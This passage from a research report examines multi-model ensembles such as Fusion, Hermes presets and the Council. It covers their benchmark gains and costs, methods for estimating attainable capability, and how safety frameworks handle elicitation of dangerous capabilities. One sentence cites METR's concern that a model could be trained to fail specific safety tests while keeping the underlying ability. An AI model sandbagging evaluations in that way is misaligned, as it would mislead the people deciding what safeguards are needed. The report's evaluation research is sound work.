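The September 2026 study by Wu and colleagues is the closest of these reports to an independent replication, although it differs from Fusion in important ways. In the system they call the Council, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered the DRACO tasks from memory, with no web access. Grok 4.6 analysed their answers, then wrote the final answer in a separate call that included only the question and the analysis. Wu and colleagues also tested direct fusion, in which Grok read and merged the three answers in one call.

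| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Council | 70.98 |
| Opus 5 alone | 70.52 |
| Direct fusion | 69.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.65 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |

The Council and Opus 5 were effectively tied, with 49 wins each and two draws. A second LLM judge, which graded 30 of the tasks, also found no clear difference between them. An oracle selector that picked the best of the three candidates for each task would have scored 72.35, so synthesis did not beat the highest score that selection alone could have reached.

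Grok, a weak writer, scored about 20 points higher after reading the candidates than it did on its own, but it still did not beat the best member. A stronger writer might have done better. Wu and colleagues did not test Opus 5 as the writer, or a panel of several Opus 5 answers.

The Council met 99% of the positive rubric criteria that all three candidates had met, 86% of those that two had met, and only 51% of those that one had met. It met just 2% of those that no candidate had met, so almost everything it got right was already in at least one candidate.

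It is unclear whether a separate analysis step helps. The Council scored 1.87 points above direct fusion overall, but direct fusion led by 1.69 points on the 68 tasks where the provider reported the same version of Grok for both methods.

Fusion beat its best member by several points and the Council did not, possibly because the Council's models could not search the web. Fusion's gain likely came in part from the extra pages its models found. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different models, writers and judges.

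### Hermes and the price of advice

Nous Research offers MoA inside Hermes, its agent software, where the ensemble must take actions as well as write answers. In a Hermes preset, one or more reference models read the conversation and give advice but can't use tools. The aggregator then writes the answer and makes every tool call. In the default preset, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro advise Opus 4.8.

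Nous Research reports that Opus advised by GPT-5.5 scores 0.8202 on the company's own test, HermesBench, compared with 0.7607 for Opus alone and 0.7412 for GPT-5.5 alone. The company takes the six-point gain as confirmation that a second perspective helps. It does not report a score for Opus advised by another copy of Opus, and OpenRouter's self-pairing result suggests that this pairing could produce much of the same gain.

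The score may also not apply to the current product. Before July 2026, the reference models gave new advice after each round of tool use. By default, they now give advice once per user message, which is cheaper. *I tried Hermes Agent's Mixture of Agents (MoA)* (Morishige, 2026) quotes the same HermesBench figures from a test of a June release, so they predate the change.

Outside measurements of cost are rare, but Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, has made some. A Hermes request with three reference models cost about 24 cents. An ordinary Hermes request without MoA used about 24,400 input tokens, which would cost about 12 cents at Opus's list price, so the ensemble roughly doubled the price. The ensemble request also cost roughly 80 times as much as sending the same question directly to Opus, but that ratio is misleading because Hermes adds a long set of instructions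 and context, while the direct call contained little more than the question.

The ensemble was also slower. It took 41 seconds to answer one simple question with the default preset, while Hermes alone took 10 seconds, though the ensemble answered another question in only 9 seconds. These were single runs on trivial tasks, such as dividing apples and oranges fairly, and the times don't measure quality.

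Other figures on waiting time are similar. Thomas estimates that a Fusion call often takes two to three times as long as a normal one. In the study by Wu and colleagues, Opus 5 took 348 seconds on average to answer alone, and the Council's two further steps added 484 seconds, making the whole process at least 2.4 times as long. The Council also generated almost three times as many output tokens as Opus 5 alone but got the same score. OpenRouter charges Fusion customers the combined price of a request's panel and analyst calls.

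These costs have influenced other products. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* presents an open-source version of Fusion in which the operator sets rules for which requests go to a panel. The vLLM team reprints OpenRouter's scores, notes that they are not its own results, and lists larger public evaluations as future work. protoLabsAI, a small developer, samples one model repeatedly because keeping several models loaded on one shared graphics card was impractical. It cites Self-MoA research and OpenRouter's self-pairing result to support this choice.

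### Same-model teams and newer single models

Developers can also use several copies of one model to divide a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes teams of agents that search the web at the same time and message each other. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. By Anthropic's estimate, the team was also almost six times as fast as a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens, though it cost more. The agents cooperate while they work, so the team is not a layered ensemble, but its score is further evidence that extra agents can help without a second model.

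Switching to a better single model can raise scores as much as using a panel. In OpenRouter's test, Fable 5 scored 6.5 points above Opus 4.8, almost exactly what Opus 4.8 gained from being paired with itself. Thomas's table has no models released after June 2026, so it does not show whether a later model scores higher than the panels. On Anthropic's scale, Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4%, six points above Opus 4.8, but it has no score for a Fusion panel graded by the same judge. The tie between Opus 5 and the Council suggests that some newer models can match a panel that includes them, at least without web access.

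Panels may matter most when the best single model is unavailable. Morishige reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, following a US government directive. Nous Research promoted its presets as a way to get capabilities beyond those of the best publicly available models. By late July, Anthropic again described Fable 5 as its most capable general-access model. OpenRouter's results give some support to using panels this way for research tasks, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together scored about as well as Fable 5, allowing for the seven missing tasks. Thomas cautions that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable 5, because DRACO omits the long-running tasks that Fable does best.

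## How to estimate the capability an ensemble can reach

OpenRouter's scores cover only the panels and settings that the company chose to try. Estimating what somebody could do with the same models is harder, because the best panel may be one that nobody has built.

### One attempt, one system, one budget

It helps to distinguish three scores. The single-attempt score is how well one model does when it answers once. The system score is how well a particular ensemble does with its models, prompts, number of calls and aggregator fixed. The attainable score is the highest system score anyone could get within a stated budget. That budget should specify the money and time allowed per question, the models and tools available, and the effort allowed for designing the system.

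In OpenRouter's test, Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% in a single attempt, and a panel of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.6%. Nobody knows what score is attainable for the price of that panel.

The attainable score is the highest true score that any design within the budget can reach, so the true score of any such design is a lower bound on it. Because a measured score can exceed the true one by luck, the safe bound is the lower end of the measured score's confidence interval. This bound applies only to questions like those in the test.

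No test gives a matching upper bound. The oracle selector's score, 1 − β, is an upper bound only for systems that choose among one panel's candidates. Another design within the budget could exceed it by changing those candidates or writing a new answer.

### Success in at least one of k attempts

When one model answers a question k times, the oracle selector's score is the chance that at least one answer is right, usually called pass@k. Trying each question exactly k times gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew 200 samples per programming problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for smaller values of k.

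Suppose a model answers a question n times and is right c times. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those answers, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only wrong answers. The estimated chance of at least one success is therefore

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

With 10 samples, 2 of them right, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 samples, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%.

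Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2% directly from the observed success rate, here 20%, gives a biased estimate. If the model's true success rate is 20%, the correct figure is 67.2%, but an evaluator will usually observe more or fewer than two successes in ten. At that true rate, the direct calculation averages 59.4% over many batches of ten samples, while the formula above averages 67.2%.

The evaluator should apply the formula to each question and then average the results. Applying it to the average success rate instead can give a very different answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten tries would succeed on 96% of them. Applying the formula to each problem's own rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

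The same method extends to mixed panels. For each question, the evaluator calculates each model's chance of giving only wrong answers and multiplies these chances together. Suppose model A was right on 2 of 10 samples and model B on 1 of 10, and the panel takes three answers from A and two from B. A's three answers are all wrong with probability 56/120, and B's two with probability 36/45. The chance that the panel contains a right answer is therefore 1 − (56/120 × 36/45) ≈ 62.7%. The multiplication is done separately for each question because the samples are independent only once the question is fixed. Across a whole test, models tend to fail on the same questions, so multiplying their average failure rates would give the wrong result.

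### When the system has to choose

A system that must return one answer usually scores well below pass@k. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference the generation–verification gap.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be large. In the 2021 programming study, one version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, at least one was correct on 77.5% of problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average token probability solved 44.5%. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples per problem from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500. At least one sample was right on 88% of problems, but the most common answer was right on 45%.

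The vote had nearly reached that level after 64 samples. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more certain to be wrong, even though they also make it more likely that the pool contains a right answer.

An outside check can close the gap between the system's score and pass@k. Running a program against good tests, checking a formal proof or trying a password gives information that the candidate answers don't contain. If the check accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the two are equal.

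Even a small error rate is costly when most candidates are wrong. Iyengar gives a formula for a system that picks at random among the candidates that pass the check:

```
a = t·p
s = t·p + f·(1 − p)
success after N samples = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

Here p is the chance that a sample is right, t is the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, and the check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.10 and s is 0.19. The success rate therefore cannot exceed 0.10/0.19 = 52.6%, however many samples the system draws. With 20 samples, the success rate is 51.9%, although the pool contains a right answer 87.8% of the time. If the check accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the limit would rise to 91.7%.

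*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured a similar loss with a small model on grade-school mathematics. One sample was right 20.9% of the time. The best of 32 samples, chosen with a perfect check, scored 77.2%. The score fell to 53.1% when the experimenters reversed 10% of the check's verdicts at random, and to 28.7% when they reversed 30%. A majority vote, which needs no check, scored 45.5%, so using the least reliable check was worse than using no check.

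A panel of LLM judges is weaker than its size suggests because the judges make similar mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. Adding more judges does little to catch such answers.

The right measure therefore depends on what the user can check. If the user can run each candidate program and see whether it works, pass@k is a fair estimate of capability, provided that the user can tolerate failed attempts. If the user has to trust one piece of written advice, pass@k can greatly overestimate capability, because the user lacks the evaluator's answer key.

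### A test that separates the explanations

An evaluator can estimate an ensemble's capability, and find out what produces it, by comparing the ensemble with several simpler systems.

| System to test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | Gives the starting point for measuring any gain |
| Best single model, one long run at the ensemble's full cost | Shows whether extra compute would help as much without an ensemble |
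| Repeated samples from that model, merged | Separates the benefit of different models from the benefit of more answers |
| Majority vote over repeated samples | Shows whether an aggregator is worth its cost |
| Fresh solve by the aggregator | Shows whether the candidates help, or only the further attempt |
| The ensemble with one member's places given to the best model | Measures what that member contributes |

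Matching methods on cost is harder than matching them on number of calls. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, aggregation calls and fresh solves had the same output limit. When every candidate was wrong, an aggregation call read 18,722 tokens on average and a fresh solve only 218, yet the fresh solve took four times as long because it wrote much more. The most direct way to measure cost is to read the charges from the provider's account, as Chen did.

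The evaluator should choose the panel on one set of questions and score it on another. The panel that wins a search wins partly by luck, so its score on the search questions is too high. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, show how large this effect can be. They trained five copies of a model, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy on 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it at least 10% of the time.

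Picking the best copy for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single copy. But when the researchers shuffled the answers randomly among the copies, which removes any real differences, the apparent advantage was still 9.6 points. When they picked copies using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the advantage fell to 2.0 points. An evaluator who trusted the 11.3-point figure might have built a router to exploit differences that barely existed.

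The best single model also needs to be chosen using the separate questions. Chen chose it using the test questions, which slightly understates the gain from combining models.

A small set of practice questions can be enough to choose a design. Iyengar's planning method uses such a set, typically with 8 to 64 samples per question, to predict the score of each possible design and choose the best. On new questions, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best design in hindsight. Each fixed rule it was compared with, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

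Running every system with several random seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. However, repeated runs are a poor substitute for more questions. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics, in which n attempts at each question are worth only

```
n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
```

independent ones for estimating an average score. Here ρ measures how strongly attempts at the same question succeed or fail together. They found values of about 0.4 to 0.6, mostly because some questions are much harder than others. At ρ = 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than two. Two or three runs on 400 questions are therefore better than a dozen runs on 100. For the same reason, confidence intervals should treat the question, not the individual answer, as the unit.

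When the evaluator removes a model, something should replace it, or the smaller panel will also use less compute. The result can still be misleading if two models contribute the same knowledge, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged even though removing both would lower it. It is therefore also worth removing similar models together.

The grader needs testing too. Chen's original grader looked for the first letter in a multiple-choice response and gave wrong scores to models that wrote long answers, changing one model's score by 26 points. An error of that size would be larger than most measured ensemble effects.

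Finally, the evaluator should repeat the main comparisons at several budgets and plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not shown the highest score the system can reach.

### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator has three models, A, B and C, and 600 short-answer questions. All figures in this example are invented. An answer from any model costs 5 cents, and merging six answers costs 10 cents. The main budget is 40 cents per question.

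The evaluator tries 30 panels on 200 of the questions. The best panel combines three answers from A, two from B and one from C, with A as the aggregator, and scores 66.5%. The evaluator discards this score and tests the panel on the remaining 400 questions, where it scores 62.0%.

| System | Cost per question | Right out of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one attempt | 5 cents | 208 | 52.0% |
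| A, fresh solve with the aggregator's settings | 6 cents | 212 | 53.0% |
| A, vote over eight samples | 40 cents | 228 | 57.0% |
| A, one long run | 40 cents | 230 | 57.5% |
| A, six samples merged by A | 40 cents | 236 | 59.0% |
| Mixed panel merged by A | 40 cents | 248 | 62.0% |
| Mixed panel, B's places given to A | 40 cents | 238 | 59.5% |
| Mixed panel, C's place given to A | 40 cents | 246 | 61.5% |
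| Oracle selector on the mixed panel | n/a | 296 | 74.0% |

Two further runs with different seeds move no score by more than 1.5 points.

The mixed panel clearly beats one attempt by A. It is right on 66 questions that A misses and wrong on 26 that A gets right, a gain of 10 points with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 14.6. Its advantage over six merged samples from A is less certain. It is right on 44 questions that the merged samples miss and wrong on 32 that they get right, a gain of 3 points with an interval of −1.3 to 7.3, so the test does not establish that including B and C helped.

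The fresh solve gains only 1 point over a single attempt, so the aggregator's settings explain little of the improvement. There is also no sign that the aggregator combines parts of wrong answers into a right one. On the 104 questions where all six candidates are wrong, it gets 6 right, while the fresh solve gets 9. The aggregator also fails on 54 of the 296 questions where at least one candidate is right, so better selection is the obvious way to seek further gains.

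The 95% interval for the mixed panel's score is 57% to 67%, so the evaluator can report an attainable score of at least 57% at 40 cents a question for a user who cannot check the answers. A user who could check them perfectly could return a correct candidate whenever there is one, and so attain the oracle's score of 74.0%. The interval for that score is 70% to 78%, which raises the lower bound to 70% for this user.

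The evaluator also tests a two-answer panel at 15 cents, which scores 56.0%, and a much larger one at $1.60, which scores 66.0%. The score is still rising with cost, so the report should state that a bigger budget would probably raise it further.

Suppose the developer planned to add safeguards if the models could reach 65%. Model A alone appears to be well below that level. The ensemble result at 40 cents is inconclusive because 65% lies inside the interval. For users who can check answers, the models exceed 65%, so a report that gave only A's 52% would have supported the wrong decision for those users.

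### How much the test budget matters

The best recent evidence on how the budget affects scores comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested three models from Anthropic's Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

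Each model could use more tokens per task than the usual limit allows, often far more. When its working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement.

The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last two columns compare one long run at the largest budget with ten runs a tenth as long. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it.

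| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
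| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

A larger budget made a big difference on two of the five benchmarks and almost none on two others. The gains on the software tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. The gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems. On capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

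These scores are closer to pass@k than to the score of a system that has to choose one answer. A run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no feedback and could not have known which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The last column is even more generous, because the grader also picks out the successful run. Users would therefore not automatically get the 28-point advantage of ten short runs on HealthBench, though a small trial suggested that an LLM selector could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

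Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even though the grader counted a success in any of the ten. An ensemble also spends its budget on many separate attempts, so it may beat several short answers from the best model and still lose to one long run of that model. This is a reason to include the single long run in the test design.

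The study did not test mixed panels or aggregators. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe the results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. They recommend reporting performance over a range of compute budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

### Low and high estimates

The software around a model can greatly affect how many problems it solves, as an older result shows. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet simple tools for running commands and editing files, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. The model solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

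They responded by making two forecasts. The low-elicitation estimate used only results from their own simple setup. The high-elicitation estimate also used the best results on public leaderboards. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 54% and 87% for SWE-Bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The researchers attribute the narrower gap on Cybench to how little effort anyone had yet put into that benchmark.

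The simple setup gives a low estimate that is comparable across models but understates what a determined user could do. Public leaderboards give a higher estimate that is closer to the attainable score, but each entry uses different software, often tuned to the benchmark. An evaluator could make both estimates for ensembles. The low one would come from a standard two-layer panel with an unmodified prompt, and the high one from the best ensemble found in a serious search, scored on new questions.

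### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may represent much more progress than ten points on another. Davidson and colleagues tried to put such gains on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement added.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match that score.
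4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is close to an ensemble. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to rate solutions, picked the best. This system beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times. Training the rater took about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, but answering a question took 200 times as much as a single answer from the smaller model.

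When no larger model allows a direct comparison, researchers interpolate. In one case, a better method of training the rater added 8 points, while 200 times as much training compute had added 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better method is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

This measure can mislead when extra training barely improves the benchmark score, since even a small enhancement then appears equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One of their calculations gave a 1.2-million-fold gain, and they acknowledge that some estimates are implausibly high. They took their data from published papers, which tend to feature the benchmarks where a method does best. They also suspect that combining enhancements gives less than the product of the separate gains.

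The calculation compares a model with larger members of the same family, so it is hard to apply to a panel of models from several companies. Such a panel has no single family, and the companies rarely publish their training compute. The calculation therefore works better for repeated samples from one open model than for a typical Mixture-of-Agents stack.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for later enhancements by applying protective measures before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. An evaluator can create this buffer by lowering the pass mark, for example by counting a task as passed if the model succeeds in 10% of attempts.

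### When to stop looking for a better ensemble

If every test gives only a lower bound, an evaluator could keep searching forever. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do, and that the right amount remains an open question.

This objection is strong against any claim to have measured a model's full capability, but weaker against an estimate for a stated budget, because the evaluator can base the budget on who might misuse the system and what resources they would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for justifying its elicitation this way. The developer's framework ties the effort to the resources of likely attackers and mentions multi-agent setups, but does not specify those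 resources. Google DeepMind also considers using more effort than an attacker would, but thinks this is probably too conservative to be a good use of safety researchers' time.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a more practical version, in which a red team stands in for someone trying to build a dangerous system from the model. If the red team is at least as capable as that person, its best result is a reasonable guide to what the person could achieve. Instead of searching endlessly, evaluators judge whether the red team is capable enough, which is easier to state but still hard to verify.

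The money and tokens in such a budget are easy to specify, but the ingenuity that goes into prompts and panels has no natural unit, and an outsider may find a better design soon after the test ends. The evaluator can at least report how many designs the team tried, how many hours it spent and how much the last round improved the score on new questions. If the last 20 panels didn't improve the score, the team had probably exhausted that kind of design, though a different kind could still do better. If those panels raised it by 4 points, the evaluator stopped too early or needs a larger safety buffer.

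## What safety evaluators ask for and whether they test ensembles

Developers test a new model for dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards it needs before release. The rules and guidance for these tests call for serious efforts to elicit those capabilities, but they mostly describe eliciting them from one model. The UK's protocol mentions several copies of a model working together, and the EU's code of practice goes further by counting other AI models among the tools a model may have.

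### Why the rules call for elicitation

A developer has limited time to test a model, but users can keep finding better ways to use it for as long as they have access. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often found hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance by up to 20 times. A developer who tested the model without these techniques would have planned safeguards for a much less capable system than the one users could build.

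Guidance from METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives three reasons for elicitation. First, others can fine-tune the model if someone steals it or the developer publishes it. Second, even if neither happens, it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompts and tools will achieve. Third, active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to pass a safety evaluation by training the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping the underlying ability. The second reason applies equally to ensembles.

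Developers sometimes miss much simpler techniques. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting" (Anthropic, 2026). Best-of-N means sampling several answers and keeping the best, so it is a single-model panel with a selector. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

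### What each document requires

Anthropic published the first company framework for managing these risks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the EU build on them. A typical framework defines capability levels and the safeguards a model needs at each level.

Google DeepMind gives a general account of elicitation in its 2025 paper and sets out its company rules in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI sets out its rules in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and has also published guidance for outside evaluators. The government documents are the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025.

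| Document | Effort required | Whose resources to match | Methods it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidance | "Moderate" effort, with the best available tools | People who might modify the model, and its ordinary users | Fine-tuning, tools, more inference compute |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | An open question | A motivated bad actor | Fine-tuning, prompting, more inference compute |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Appropriate" for the threat | People likely to build systems with the model | Scaffolding, inference compute, "other augmentations" |
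| OpenAI's guidance for evaluators | The "strongest credible" setup | A capable user | Tools, scaffolding, budget |
| AI Security Institute's protocol | Enough to test models at the upper limit of their abilities | Malicious actors with varying skill and compute | Best of several answers, copies of the model that debate |
| EU Code of Practice | At least state of the art | Relevant misuse actors, and expected use | Compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompts |

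(Scaffolding is the software around a model that manages its steps and tools.)

METR's procedure is the most detailed. Evaluators first improve the system on a set of practice tasks and sort its failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as those caused by a badly formatted prompt, have an easy fix that works everywhere, so evaluators fix them or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt others. Evaluators then run the test tasks and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests that another team ideally try to prove them wrong.

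METR's list does not include other companies' models, but its procedure could cover them. Evaluators who expected a second model to raise the score dramatically could not honestly sign the declaration. The failures that an ensemble fixes would probably count as tradeoffs, because reading other answers helps on some tasks and hurts on others. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

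In the AI Security Institute's multi-agent example, "several instances of the model" criticise or debate one another. The example doesn't combine different models, but using one model may still capture much of an ensemble's gain, as it did when OpenRouter paired Opus 4.8 with itself. The institute also notes that not all malicious actors have enough compute for multi-agent methods, which is another reason to test at several budgets.

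The Google DeepMind framework commits the company to assessing "systems that will likely be produced with the model", given specific threats. A mixed ensemble could be such a system, although the framework does not define the "other augmentations" it mentions. Google DeepMind also says its evaluations should be conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than it does. It makes a partial exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up the work, and where it may also use its own progress as evidence.

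OpenAI commits to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying that it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. In its guidance for evaluators, OpenAI also asks for the tools, the budget and the reasons for thinking the setup credible. A reader could then see whether the evaluators had tried an ensemble.

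Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of its deployed models, rather than one model at a time, but they don't cover other companies' models. That month it also said that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. A modest gain from an ensemble matters more when a model is close to a threshold.

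### The EU Code and other companies' models

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the developers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

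The Code lists "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with interactions between models and the ability to run many copies in parallel. It also requires developers to test a model the way they expect it to be used. They must include the scaffolding and tools found in products that already use similar models, if they know of those products and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model. OpenRouter and Nous Research openly sell ensembles of different companies' models, so the Code arguably already requires some developers to test them. But the section on elicitation does not mention ensembles by name, and a developer could argue for a narrower reading.

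The Code also leaves the required budget for elicitation unclear. Its security section describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. For elicitation, it tells developers to match the relevant misuse actors but gives no comparable figures. Evaluators must have enough compute for long and parallel runs, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Two developers could meet these conditions and still search very different numbers of panels.

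A model can also qualify for lighter treatment if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed. One condition is that it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. That makes sense for models that people use alone, but a weaker model can still contribute to a panel, as in the CLadder experiment. The Code's other conditions might rule out lighter treatment in such a case, since the developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario, but that requirement helps only if the developer considers the combination.

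METR (2025) has turned the Code's requirements into a model framework that companies can adapt. Like the Code, the framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and it adds appropriate safety margins.

### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published tests with the Code's wording. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At least some dangerous-capability tests therefore use repeated sampling.

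Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a BrowseComp result for a team of ten agents, which is good evidence that Anthropic can test multi-agent systems. But we can infer little from it about how much the same team would gain on a biology or cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives separate classifications to the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and finds that none reaches that level in AI self-improvement. Ensemble tests would matter most for the self-improvement finding. A stronger system could overturn a conclusion that a model is below a threshold, whereas it would add little to a conclusion that the model has already crossed it. (OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, which an ensemble might reach before any of its members.)

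In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. When elicitation is incomplete, it is sensible for a developer to act on a capability it cannot rule out, because it can then add safeguards without first finding the best ensemble.

Outside reviewers have asked for more detail on such tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that prepares its test version to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that a threat actor might use. The reviewers gave this developer only 25% for explaining how later enhancements affect its assessments. They wanted it to consider how much more a reasoning model can gain from extra inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues support that criticism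 with their finding that a fixed budget can increasingly understate capability as models improve.

### The case for testing combinations

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that evaluators should use the best available enhancements when they test for dangerous capabilities. Taken literally, this advice includes using the strongest available combination of models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns more directly that evaluation can fail when tests assess components separately but the important behaviour emerges from their combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own.

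Experimental evidence also indicates that results for a bare model do not always carry over to a larger system. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models alone and in three kinds of scaffold, with 60,112 scored evaluations in the main study. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. On average, a multi-agent scaffold lowered the safety score by only 0.8 points. A map-reduce scaffold, which divides a question among several calls and merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points.

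Some individual results changed much more than the averages. On the sycophancy test, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each configuration. But part of the effect was a measurement artifact, because the scaffold dropped the answer options from most of the smaller calls, which turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The study measured how safely models behave, and scaffolding may affect dangerous capabilities differently.

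### The case for measuring what a model adds

The main objection to testing ensembles is a practical one, that there are too many combinations to try. A pool of 20 models gives 177,100 possible six-model panels, with repeats allowed, before varying the prompts or choosing an aggregator. Google DeepMind already sees no clear stopping point when eliciting a single model's capabilities, and combining models makes the search much larger.

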